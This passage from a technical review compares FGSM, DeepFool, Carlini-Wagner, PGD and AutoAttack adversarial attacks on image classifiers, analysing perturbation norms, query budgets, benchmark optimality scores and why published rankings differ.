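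The range also appears in practice. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, ran attacks that limit the L1 norm, the sum of all the absolute changes, and then capped the change to any single pixel value. On ViT-B/16, an ImageNet vision transformer, a cap of 4/255 reduced the median largest change by 96% under the same L1 limit. One attack's success rate rose from 63.5% to 67.3%. A cap can't create new adversarial examples, so the attack without the cap must have missed some.

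Trimming the finished perturbations to the cap, instead of searching within it, lowered the success rate by up to 88 percentage points. This is the same effect as in the four-pixel result, but much larger. The failure of a trimmed L2 attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness in L-infinity.

Image size also complicates L2 comparisons. The vision transformer that Korotkova and Katrutsa tested takes CIFAR-10 images at 224 by 224 pixels, seven times their original width and height. If each original pixel becomes a 7-by-7 block of identical pixels, the L2 norm of a perturbation grows sevenfold while its L-infinity norm stays the same. An FGSM perturbation with an epsilon of 8/255 has an L2 norm of 1.7 at the original size and 12.2 at the larger one.

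### The 2016 distances in L2

Carlini and Wagner compared their attack with their own implementations of DeepFool and FGSM. They used the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1,000 ImageNet images that the Inception v3 network labelled correctly. For FGSM they searched for the smallest epsilon that worked on each image, which turns FGSM into a minimum-norm attack and makes the comparison fairer. The table gives mean L2 distances for the easiest wrong class. The FGSM row shows their L-infinity figures converted to L2 with the factors above.

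| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| FGSM, converted | 4.8 to 6.2 | 0.83 | 2.1 |

DeepFool's mean distance is 1.6 times Carlini-Wagner's on MNIST, 5 times on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 times on ImageNet.

Dividing an L2 distance by √n gives the typical change per pixel value, which makes distances on different datasets easier to compare. For Carlini-Wagner this is about 12/255 on MNIST, 0.8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.16/255 on ImageNet. A typical change of less than one level (1/255) means that most values in the saved image file don't change. If every change were exactly one level, the ImageNet L2 norm of 0.32 would allow only about 6,700 of the 268,203 values to change.

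The CIFAR-10 column needs more caution than the other two. The network was only 80% accurate, and Carlini and Wagner point out that an image that is already misclassified needs a change of zero in the easiest case. If about a fifth of the distances are zero, the mean over the other images is about 0.21, not 0.17. (They avoided the problem on ImageNet by using only images that the network labelled correctly.)

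The DeepFool figure of 0.85 is harder to accept. It is slightly larger than FGSM's converted figure, although DeepFool minimises L2 and FGSM doesn't. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues later ran DeepFool on a CIFAR-10 network with the same architecture and found a median distance of 0.15. Some of the gap could arise because a mean can be well above a median and because the two networks were trained separately, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a factor of more than five.

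This is probably because the 2016 implementation used probabilities instead of logits. Carlini and Wagner write that DeepFool fails on defensively distilled networks because the gradient of the softmax output is almost always zero. Only a version that uses probabilities would fail for that reason, and it would also take steps that are too long on a confident network. So the factor of 5 on CIFAR-10 is probably due more to the implementation than to DeepFool itself, and the ratios for MNIST and ImageNet may be too high for the same reason.

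### The 2016 distances in L-infinity

Carlini and Wagner compared their L-infinity attack with FGSM and with iterative FGSM, which takes repeated small steps. The mean distances below cover only successful attacks, and the success rate is in brackets where it was below 100%.

| Wrong class | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | Carlini-Wagner | 0.13 | 0.0092 | 0.004 |
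| Easiest | FGSM | 0.22 | 0.015 (99%) | 0.004 |
| Easiest | Iterative FGSM | 0.14 | 0.0078 | 0.004 |
| Random | Carlini-Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| Random | FGSM | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| Random | Iterative FGSM | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |
| Hardest | Carlini-Wagner | 0.23 | 0.019 | 0.01 |
| Hardest | FGSM | none (0%) | 0.34 (1%) | none (0%) |
| Hardest | Iterative FGSM | 0.26 | 0.023 | 0.03 (98%) |

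Carlini-Wagner's advantage is much smaller in L∞ than in L2. On CIFAR-10, iterative FGSM needed a smaller mean perturbation than Carlini-Wagner for the easiest target class (0.0078 against 0.0092), even though the Carlini-Wagner paper describes its attacks as never worse than earlier ones. Carlini-Wagner needed the smaller perturbation when the target was random or hard.

All three attacks tied at 0.004 on ImageNet, but that is about 1/255, the smallest change an image file can record, so we can't tell from the tie which attack searches best. Carlini and Wagner also state that they could get any desired label on ImageNet by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value. This can't have been true of every image, because their mean perturbations of 0.006 for a random class and 0.01 for the least likely class are larger than 1/255.

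FGSM's 0.004 on ImageNet is doubtful for another reason. It implies that FGSM fooled Inception v3 on nearly every image at an epsilon of about 1/255, yet Dong, Liao and colleagues measured an FGSM success rate of only 72.3% on the same network at 16/255. Searching over epsilon helps FGSM, because an image counts as fooled if any epsilon works, but it can't explain why so many images would need only the smallest one. So the converted distance of 2.1 is probably too low.

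FGSM did badly when it had to produce a chosen label, a weakness that untargeted tests don't show. It moves the image along one straight line, and the target class must score higher than every other class somewhere on that line. With 1,000 classes, some other class usually scores higher all the way along it. On ImageNet, FGSM had a 2% success rate for a random target class, and its successes needed a mean epsilon of 0.064, about ten times Carlini-Wagner's 0.006.

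### One epsilon for every image

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already compared DeepFool with FGSM in 2015, but they gave FGSM one epsilon for all the images, the smallest that fooled 90% of them. In the table, the L2 columns give the average length of the perturbation as a fraction of the image's length, and the L-infinity columns give the average of the perturbation's largest value as a fraction of the image's largest value. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured L-infinity only on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using the L-infinity version of DeepFool.

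| Network | DeepFool, L2 | FGSM, L2 | DeepFool, L-infinity | FGSM, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.015 | 0.028 |
| ImageNet, CaffeNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | | |
| ImageNet, GoogLeNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | | |

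FGSM's perturbations are 3.5 to 5 times as long as DeepFool's on the smaller images, and 13 and 25 times as long on the two ImageNet networks. On the MNIST LeNet, FGSM's perturbation is as long as the image.

The 90% rule accounts for part of this. If ten images have smallest working epsilons of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.10, their mean is 0.055, but the rule sets epsilon to 0.09 for all ten. FGSM then looks 1.6 times worse than it would with a separate search for each image. DeepFool stops separately on each image, so the rule doesn't inflate its average.

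The rule inflates FGSM's perturbation size most when the network's accuracy curve under FGSM has a long plateau. Inception v3's error rate under FGSM, for example, stayed below 70% up to an epsilon of 32/255. Reaching 90% on such a network requires an epsilon beyond the plateau, even though most of the images FGSM can fool need only a very small one. GoogLeNet is an earlier network from the same family, so this may explain its factor of 25.

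Measuring FGSM in L2 puts it at a disadvantage. In the L-infinity columns, which remove that disadvantage, its perturbations are only 1.9 to 3 times as large as DeepFool's. The 2016 results, which used a separate epsilon for each image, are similar. FGSM's perturbations there were 1.7 times as large as the best attack's on MNIST and 1.9 times as large on CIFAR-10. FGSM's search is therefore about two times worse on these early networks when any wrong label counts as success, and much of the larger gap in the L2 columns comes from the norm and the 90% rule.

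### Distances on newer networks

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured both minimum-norm attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, on larger networks, including a vision transformer. Their Carlini-Wagner results allow a direct comparison with their DeepFool results, which appeared earlier alongside those of newer attacks. All figures are median L2 distances.

| Network | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | Ratio |
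|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/16 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 without pooling | 0.18 | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 with max-pooling | 0.25 | 0.90 | 3.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 1.17 | 1.36 | 1.2 |

Carlini-Wagner finds the smallest perturbation in every row, usually by a factor of about two. The gap nearly closes on the adversarially trained network. This fits the finding that adversarial training makes a network's response much less curved, since DeepFool's linear steps are then more accurate.

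The vision transformer isn't noticeably more robust than the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues conclude from results like these that the two types of network may not differ much in robustness. For L2 distances, this conclusion holds only if they measured both types' perturbations at the same image size, because enlarging the images to 224 by 224 would make the transformer's distances seven times larger.

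Carlini-Wagner's distances also exceed the true minimum. Its medians on WRN-28-10, ViT-B/16 and the ordinary ResNet-50 were 1.3 to 2.3 times those of SuperDeepFool, the corrected version of DeepFool. On an ordinary MNIST network, though, Carlini-Wagner's median was 1.35 and the best attack's was 1.34. The 2016 mean of 1.36 on MNIST is therefore still close to the best result.

On an MNIST network trained for robustness, Carlini-Wagner found adversarial examples for only 4.6% of the images, so testing with it alone would have made the network seem almost immune. DeepFool succeeded on 93.4%, although its perturbations were far larger than necessary. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues don't explain why Carlini-Wagner failed.

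On two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, DeepFool's median L-infinity perturbations were 0.031 and 0.043, about 60% larger than the 0.019 and 0.027 found by an L-infinity version of SuperDeepFool. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031, so DeepFool's result suggests that about half the images on the first network survive at that limit. SuperDeepFool's smaller median shows that fewer than half do.

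### The shapes of the three curves

For the four-pixel classifier, doubling an image's margin doubles its distance from the boundary, so the attacks' robustness curves have the same basic shape. On an L2 axis, FGSM's curve is Carlini-Wagner's stretched to the right by a factor of 1.2, and DeepFool's is the same curve stretched by 1.02. A kappa of 3 instead adds 0.5 to every distance, which shifts the whole curve to the right and leaves accuracy unchanged up to an epsilon of 0.5. A flat section at the start of a curve may therefore come from a high kappa rather than a robust classifier.

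On deep networks, the curves no longer have the same shape. The Carlini-Wagner curve starts at the clean accuracy and falls steeply, crossing 50% at an L2 norm of about 0.12 on WRN-28-10. It normally reaches zero because the attack can keep increasing c until it succeeds. DeepFool's curve also falls without a plateau, but it crosses 50% at about 0.26 and can stop just above zero, as on ViT-B/16, where DeepFool failed on 1.8% of the images.

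FGSM's curve has a long tail. The results that Korotkova and Katrutsa reported for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 look like this after conversion:

| Epsilon (L-infinity) | L2 norm | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 94.4% |
| 8/255 | 1.7 | 50.7% |
| 16/255 | 3.5 | 41.5% |
| 32/255 | 7.0 | 32.6% |
| 64/255 | 13.9 | 20.9% |

At an L2 norm of 1.7, FGSM leaves half of the images correctly labelled. Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool would probably cause nearly all of the images to be misclassified at that norm, judging by their median perturbation sizes on other ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. At 13.9, FGSM still leaves a fifth of the images correctly labelled, although the perturbation has half the norm of the change that turns a black image uniform mid-grey.

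The plateau also makes FGSM's median unreliable. On ResNet-56, accuracy levels off close to 50%, so the median is at least about 8/255. Dong and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on which FGSM's first steep drop took accuracy well below 50%, and the median was only 0.005, or 1.3/255. A small difference in the height of the plateau can therefore change the median severalfold.

Converting the units doesn't remove the plateau, since it multiplies every epsilon by the same number. In L-infinity, FGSM's curve starts close to DeepFool's and then separates. On the network that Dong and colleagues tested, the two attacks' medians were less than 1/255 apart, but at 8/255 only DeepFool reduced accuracy to zero.

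If an attack fails completely, its curve stays flat at about the clean accuracy. Carlini-Wagner's curve on the robust MNIST network is nearly flat because the attack found few adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner found that FGSM and DeepFool failed on defensively distilled networks, so those two attacks' curves would have been flat there. Carlini-Wagner's curve still fell to zero. Distillation only moved it to the right, raising the mean distance for the easiest class on CIFAR-10 from 0.17 to 0.36.

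A full curve can also separate networks that look identical at the usual epsilon. When Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran PGD on ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, both versions had 0% accuracy at 8/255. At 2/255, the version with pooling kept 28% accuracy and the other kept 9.3%. Carlini-Wagner's median distances, 0.25 with pooling and 0.18 without, rank the two networks in the same order without requiring a choice of epsilon.

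Papers on current models rarely put all three curves on one axis. *Protego* (2025), which proposes a detector for attacks on vision transformers, at least lists both the L2 and the L-infinity norms beside each attack's success rate, so no conversion is needed. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) tests all three attacks on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, but measures accuracy against an L-infinity epsilon for FGSM and against an L2 norm for the other two.

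On a shared L2 axis, these curves would hardly overlap. At 224 by 224 pixels, FGSM's smallest recordable step, 1/255, has an L2 norm of 1.5. The median norms for an ordinary ResNet-50 were 0.21 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.31 for DeepFool. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* also uses the TorchAttacks version of Carlini-Wagner, whose fixed c could make the curve level off above zero even though adversarial examples exist within the same distance.

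## What more iterations and computation achieve

FGSM finishes in two queries, while a Carlini-Wagner search can take hundreds of thousands, so extra computation affects the three attacks very differently.

### FGSM in small steps

FGSM takes a single step, which is why Kurakin and colleagues called it the "fast" method. An attacker can use extra queries only to try other values of epsilon in the same direction.

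Kurakin and colleagues also introduced the basic iterative method, or iterative FGSM, which takes many steps of a smaller size, alpha, and computes a new gradient before each one:

next image = clip(current image + alpha × sign(gradient at the current image))

Clipping keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1 and within epsilon of its original value. Suppose epsilon is 8/255 and alpha is 2/255. A pixel whose gradient stays positive reaches the limit after four steps and stays there, because clipping cancels every later step. If the gradient turns negative after two steps, the pixel moves back down and may end 8/255 below its original value, where FGSM would have left it 8/255 above. On a linear classifier with two classes, the gradient signs never change and the iterative method ends where FGSM does, so any gain on a deep network comes from sign changes.

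Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same attack as the basic iterative method. After each step, it projects the image onto the epsilon ball, the set of all images within epsilon of the original, by moving it to the nearest point in the ball. In L-infinity this is the clipping just described, and in L2 it shortens any perturbation longer than epsilon to a length of epsilon. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a public attack library, treats the basic iterative method as PGD without a random start. The CleverHans report describes PGD as restarting from many points in the ball.

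Random starts help when the gradient at the original image is misleading. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), sharp curvature near an image can hide the direction in which the loss rises fastest, which hurts single-step attacks most. Starting from a random nearby point gives a different gradient. Running PGD from ten starting points takes ten times the computation, and an image counts as robust only if all ten runs fail.

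### More steps or a larger epsilon

Epsilon and the number of steps are set separately, but an attack with too few steps can't make full use of a large epsilon. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes that Kurakin and colleagues used a step of 1 on the 0 to 255 scale and set the number of steps to the smaller of epsilon + 4 and 1.25 × epsilon. That gives 5 steps at an epsilon of 4, 20 at 16 and 36 at 32. They chose this rule by trial so that the image could reach the edge of the epsilon ball without too much computation. With an epsilon of 32 but only 5 steps, no pixel could move by more than 5, so the attack would do no better than at an epsilon of 5. If the number of steps stayed at 5, accuracy would level off as epsilon grew because of the step limit, not because of the network.

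Once the steps can reach the edge of the epsilon ball, adding more of them searches the same ball more thoroughly. Accuracy has to level off because it can't fall below the share of images that have no adversarial example in that ball. More steps can only bring measured accuracy closer to this minimum, while a larger epsilon can lower the minimum itself.

Accuracy may also level off well above its minimum because the search can get stuck. If the best change for a pixel is 3/255 and alpha is 2/255, an attack that starts at the original image will alternate between 2/255 and 4/255 however many steps it takes. Smaller steps or a different starting point would help more than additional steps of the same size.

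Extra steps can still change the adversarial examples after accuracy has levelled off. *Exploiting epistemic uncertainty of the deep learning models to generate adversarial samples* (2021) distinguishes between stopping iterative FGSM as soon as the label is wrong and running all its steps, which pushes the image far past the decision boundary. Both can give the same accuracy under attack, but the network is usually more confident in its mistakes after the full run. When Ozbulak and colleagues ran a targeted version for 100 steps on ImageNet, the network gave the target class an average probability above 0.9.

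### DeepFool stops after a few iterations

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations to change the label. They also measured how long DeepFool, FGSM and the L-BFGS attack each took to produce one adversarial example. L-BFGS is an earlier minimum-norm attack by Szegedy and colleagues that, like Carlini-Wagner, solves a series of optimisation problems.

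| Network | FGSM | DeepFool | L-BFGS attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 20 ms | 110 ms | over 4 s |
| MNIST, fully connected | 10 ms | 50 ms | over 2 s |
| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 180 ms | 1,100 ms | over 50 s |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 50 ms | 220 ms | over 7 s |
| ImageNet, CaffeNet | 50 ms | 510 ms | |
| ImageNet, GoogLeNet | 80 ms | 800 ms | |

The first four rows come from a 2015 laptop and the last two from a small graphics card, so times are best compared within a row. DeepFool took four to six times as long as FGSM on the smaller images and ten times as long on ImageNet. The gap is larger than one would expect from DeepFool's iteration count because each iteration needs a gradient for every class it considers.

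Later query counts fit this account. Cinà and colleagues ran the original DeepFool code on five CIFAR-10 networks. On an undefended network, it averaged 4 forward and 24 backward passes per image. Each iteration takes about ten backward passes, one for each class, so the attack ran for between two and three iterations. The network that needed the most iterations took about five.

Giving DeepFool more queries hardly improves its perturbations. On the undefended network, the Foolbox version used 161 queries and the original code used 28. The Foolbox version succeeded on 100% of the images, compared with 96.3% for the original, but the two tied on the benchmark's measure of perturbation size. On the most demanding network, the Foolbox version used almost 2,000 queries and scored 57.6%, while the original code used about 58 and scored 58.0%.

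### Where Carlini-Wagner's computation goes

The Carlini-Wagner attack, by contrast, can keep shrinking the perturbation for thousands of steps. But most of the 10,000 steps that Carlini and Wagner ran for each value of the trade-off constant c achieved little. They report that Adam came within 95% of the optimum in the first 1,000 steps in 92% of cases, and that they ran all 10,000 for completeness. Stopping at 1,000 would cut the total for all 20 values of c from about 400,000 queries to 40,000. (The "optimum" is presumably the best result for that value of c, which may still be larger than the true smallest perturbation.)

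Twenty values of c are also more than most images need. Halving the search interval 20 times narrows it about a millionfold, but perturbation size usually depends only weakly on c once the attack succeeds.

Running too few steps for each c or trying too few values of c causes problems, and the two cuts can make each other worse. Suppose a certain c would succeed after 300 steps, but the attack stops at 100. The search records a failure and moves to a larger c, which reaches the wrong class sooner but by the greedy route that tends to end at a more distant part of the boundary. The attack still succeeds, but with a larger perturbation than necessary.

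Trying too few values of c can make the attack fail outright. If the search starts at 0.01 and multiplies c by ten after every failure, then on an image that needs a c of 3.2, the attack fails at 0.01, 0.1 and 1 before it succeeds at 10. If the attack were limited to three values, that image would appear robust. A fourth value would let it succeed, but c would be about three times larger than necessary, with no runs left to reduce it.

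Carlini and Wagner say their attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 and L-infinity attacks, and about 10 times slower than iterative FGSM. They gave no exact times because running hundreds of attacks at once on a graphics card had made their L2 attack 10 to 100 times faster, but they hadn't done the same for all the others. No attack took more than a few minutes per image, so the running time would hardly deter a real attacker. It matters much more to someone testing thousands of images or generating adversarial examples during training.

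### How many steps each loss needs

Ozbulak and colleagues tested whether the Carlini-Wagner loss itself makes the attack slow. On ImageNet, they counted how many steps it took with each loss before the network predicted the target class. They multiplied every gradient by the same constant in one experiment, and in the other they rescaled each step so that the absolute pixel changes always added up to the same total.

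| Source of the step | Mean steps, same multiplier | Mean steps, same total change per step |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 114 | 55 |
| Sign of the cross-entropy gradient (iterative FGSM) | 80 | 116 |
| Target's logit alone | 134 | 80 |
| Carlini-Wagner loss | 126 | 95 |

Iterative FGSM needs the fewest steps when the attacks use the same multiplier, because taking the sign replaces many tiny gradient values with full-sized ones, which moves the image farther per step. But it needs the most steps when every step makes the same total change. The number of steps varied a lot between images, with standard deviations from 28 to 73.

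Ozbulak and colleagues go too far, for L-infinity attacks, in concluding that iterative FGSM's reputation for speed is a misconception. Equalising the total change puts the sign step at a disadvantage, because it spreads the change evenly over all the pixels instead of concentrating it on the most influential ones. This even spread keeps the largest change to any pixel small, and they found that iterative FGSM's perturbations were much smaller in L-infinity than those of the other attacks.

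Computing 250 steps took 4.05 to 4.30 seconds in one experiment and 5.6 to 5.8 seconds in the other, depending on the loss function. The Carlini-Wagner loss was the slowest both times, but only about 4 to 6% slower than the fastest. Most of the attack's running time therefore comes from its repeated searches rather than from its loss.

### AttackBench: the same query limit for every attack

*AttackBench*, by Cinà and colleagues, limited every attack to 2,000 queries per image, enough for 1,000 steps with one forward and one backward pass each. Comparisons between attacks usually let each one run for as long as its designers intended. *AttackBench* tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, and a selection of them on four ImageNet networks.

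The benchmark puts a wrapper around the network to count the passes through it. After 2,000 queries, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a gradient of zero, so the attack makes no further progress even if it keeps running. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example found so far, since some implementations return only the last one. Most Carlini-Wagner implementations would have far exceeded the limit, so Cinà and colleagues reduced the number of steps and the search over c to fit. For FGSM and other fixed-budget attacks, they searched for the smallest epsilon that worked on each image.

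The benchmark scores each attack by its optimality, which compares areas under robustness curves. For each image, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found. These distances give the best available curve, which reaches zero at some epsilon, E. Then

optimality = (clean accuracy × E − area under the attack's curve) / (clean accuracy × E − area under the best curve)

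with both areas measured from 0 to E. An attack that matches the best result on every image scores 100%, and one that finds nothing within E scores zero.

Suppose a network labels five images correctly, and the best distances are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. E is then 0.7, and the area under the best curve is the mean distance, 0.4. An attack that finds distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2 has an area of 0.48, because the last two are capped at 0.7. Its optimality is (0.7 − 0.48) / (0.7 − 0.4), or 73%. It would get the same score if it had failed on the last two images. An attack that doubled all the best distances would score 53%, so the score isn't a ratio of distances.

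The table gives L2 optimality, in percent, on the five CIFAR-10 networks. FGSM here is the L2 version, which steps along the gradient instead of its sign. The "certified" network was trained so that a lower bound on its robustness can be proved, and the "calibrated" network was trained to have low confidence on adversarial examples. The "k-winners" network passes on only the largest outputs of each layer, which makes its gradients unreliable.

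| Attack and source of the code | Undefended | Certified | Calibrated | k-winners | Adversarially trained | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, Foolbox | 45.5 | 45.6 | 25.6 | 38.6 | 35.9 | 38.2 |
| DeepFool, original | 67.2 | 58.0 | 27.1 | 1.2 | 50.0 | 40.7 |
| Carlini-Wagner, AdvLib | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner, Foolbox | 95.8 | 58.3 | 77.0 | 67.3 | 94.4 | 78.6 |
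| Carlini-Wagner, CleverHans | 95.5 | 44.0 | 95.2 | 61.2 | 95.5 | 78.3 |
| Carlini-Wagner, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 84.8 | 46.6 | 88.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 | 69.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner, TorchAttacks | 65.3 | 60.3 | 44.8 | 69.3 | 84.4 | 64.8 |

The three Carlini-Wagner versions that reached about 96% on the undefended network used at most a two-hundredth of the queries in the original evaluation. Using fewer queries therefore did little harm there, at least compared with other attacks under the same limit. A longer run might have found smaller perturbations than any attack in the benchmark did. On the certified network, no version got much above 60%.

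DeepFool does well for its small number of queries. On the undefended network it scores 67.2% with 28 queries, while FGSM scores 45.5% with 60, most of them used to search for epsilon. But fewer queries don't always mean less time. In the benchmark's timing, the original DeepFool code took 32.9 seconds, while the Foolbox version took 21.2 seconds with almost six times as many queries. AdvLib's Carlini-Wagner took 261.5 seconds.

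The k-winners column shows that an attack can succeed often without finding small perturbations. DeepFool changed the label on 91.9% of the images but scored only 1.2%, which means nearly all its perturbations were longer than E, the distance at which the best attacks had already fooled the network on every image. DeepFool calculates the length of its steps from the gradient, so an unreliable gradient can make them much too long. FGSM's search over epsilon partly protects it from this error, which probably explains its higher score on this network.

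In L-infinity, the benchmark also shows how much iterations add to FGSM.

| Attack and source of the code | Undefended | Certified | Calibrated | k-winners | Adversarially trained | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, Foolbox | 56.2 | 84.1 | 62.1 | 51.8 | 60.3 | 62.9 |
| Iterative FGSM, Foolbox | 98.4 | 95.1 | 98.3 | 83.5 | 98.0 | 94.6 |
| DeepFool, Foolbox | 67.0 | 79.5 | 27.0 | 0.9 | 59.7 | 46.8 |
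| Carlini-Wagner, AdvLib | 61.0 | 77.0 | 0.6 | 81.4 | 94.9 | 63.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 42.3 | 69.2 | 61.7 | 57.9 | 81.1 | 62.5 |

Iterative FGSM ran about 100 steps at each of ten epsilons and averaged a score of 94.6%, compared with 62.9% for plain FGSM. The smallest gain was on the certified network, where plain FGSM already scored 84.1%. Plain FGSM could use only 60 of the 2,000 queries allowed, so a higher limit would not have helped it.

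The best attacks in the benchmark are newer than all three. In L2, DDN and Auto-PGD led with 92.9% each. DDN is a minimum-norm attack that adjusts the direction and length of the perturbation separately, and Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that changes its own step size. In L-infinity, two versions of Auto-PGD scored about 97.5%. Cinà and colleagues observe that nearly all the leading attacks rescale the gradient, so that its size doesn't determine the size of the step, and that none of the top-ranked ones uses a fixed step size. An attack's performance therefore depends on how it uses its queries as well as on how many it has.

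### AutoAttack and ensembles with a query limit

Even the leading attacks did worse alone than in combination, so testers now usually run several together. The standard combination is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020. It consists of Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD with a loss based on logit differences, the minimum-norm attack FAB, and Square, which uses random search instead of gradients. The four run in sequence at one fixed epsilon.

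AutoAttack uses more queries on networks that resist it better. Scionis and colleagues measured averages from under 200 queries per image, for networks that it reduced to zero accuracy, to 7,566 for one that kept 77.1% accuracy. The average rises by about 96 queries for each percentage point of accuracy that remains. We would expect this if AutoAttack skips the remaining attacks once an early attack succeeds on an image, and uses nearly 10,000 queries on an image that survives all four.

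Scionis and colleagues built ensembles with fixed limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. Their pool contained seven newer minimum-norm attacks, including DDN and a minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD, but not FGSM, DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner. Each attack could run for up to 500 steps, restart from random points, or aim at particular wrong classes. A simple algorithm assigned the queries by repeatedly choosing the addition that raised optimality most per query. It distributed them very unevenly. For example, the 4,000-query L-infinity ensemble gave 800 queries to one attack and the other 3,200 to two forms of Auto-PGD and their restarts.

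The ensembles were chosen using 17 robust networks and tested on 13 others. The table shows on how many of those 13 the 12,000-query ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack.

| Norm | Optimality over the whole curve | Accuracy at AutoAttack's usual epsilon | Mean difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 | 10 | Ensemble 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 12 | 13 | Ensemble 1.5 points lower |
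| L-infinity | 10 | 5 | AutoAttack 0.2 points lower |

The ensembles were clearly stronger than AutoAttack in L2. The largest gap was on an ImageNet network that kept 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. In L-infinity, AutoAttack was slightly better at the epsilon where testers normally use it.

The results for whole curves are less clear-cut than they look from the counts. Each AutoAttack run measures accuracy at only one epsilon, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten and joined the points with straight lines. They also measured optimality against the best results from their own pool, which favours ensembles drawn from that pool. Neither problem affects the accuracies at a single epsilon.

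In the same experiments, accuracy leveled off once the search was already strong. Increasing the number of queries from 4,000 to 12,000 lowered the average accuracy of the 13 networks by about 0.1 percentage points for L-infinity attacks, 0.5 for L2 and 1.5 for L1. Scionis and colleagues suggest that L-infinity attacks are closest to their limit because researchers have worked on that norm the most.

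More queries also had little effect on how the defences ranked. Scionis and colleagues ranked them without choosing an epsilon by dividing the area under each network's robustness curve by the area under an ideal curve, built from the most robust network's distance for each image. The order was the same at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries in six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, and the differences in the other two were small.

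Changing epsilon had a much larger effect. Besides the CIFAR-10 reshuffling in L2, all ten ImageNet networks moved at least two places in the L-infinity ranking. For example, at the usual L2 epsilon of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a network trained only against L-infinity attacks kept 70.3% accuracy, while one trained against three norms at once kept 58.9%. Their curves cross at larger epsilons, and over the whole range the network trained against three norms came out slightly ahead, with 60.4% of the ideal area compared with 59.5%.

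## Why published rankings of the attacks disagree

When researchers compare the attacks by L2 distance, Carlini-Wagner usually ranks first, DeepFool second and FGSM last. Many researchers instead run each attack once, with one group of settings, and compare the classifier's remaining accuracy. Their rankings often differ from the L2 ranking and from each other, mostly because the researchers set up and scored the attacks differently.

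### Three studies with different winners

Zarras et al. (2025), in *Testing the limits*, ran FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on five networks they trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. FGSM used an epsilon of 0.2, DeepFool used up to 100 iterations with an overshoot of 0.000001, and Carlini-Wagner used up to 10 steps with a kappa of 0.1. They found that DeepFool caused the most severe and consistent drops in accuracy, while Carlini-Wagner was the least consistent. The table gives accuracy in percent under two of the attacks, calculated from the clean accuracies and the reported drops.

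| Network | MNIST, clean | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, FGSM | Fashion-MNIST, Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 92 | 24 | 81 | 87 | 33 | 55 |
| LeNet | 91 | 80 | 85 | 82 | 39 | 54 |
| Simple convolutional | 96 | 12 | 10 | 89 | 25 | 11 |
| MobileNetV2 | 96 | 88 | 79 | 84 | 19 | 9 |
| VGG11 | 96 | 92 | 94 | 87 | 27 | 74 |

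Carlini-Wagner almost completely defeated the simple convolutional network but had little effect on VGG11. Zarras et al. attribute this difference to architecture, but they say in one place that the attack leaves complex models largely unaffected and in another that it is more effective against them. They also suggest that the attack doesn't rely heavily on gradients, although it works by gradient descent.

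In the CIFAR-10 results, MobileNetV2 was only 18% accurate on clean images, so no attack could lower its accuracy by more than 18 points. Its 3-point drop under FGSM is therefore a poor measure of its robustness.

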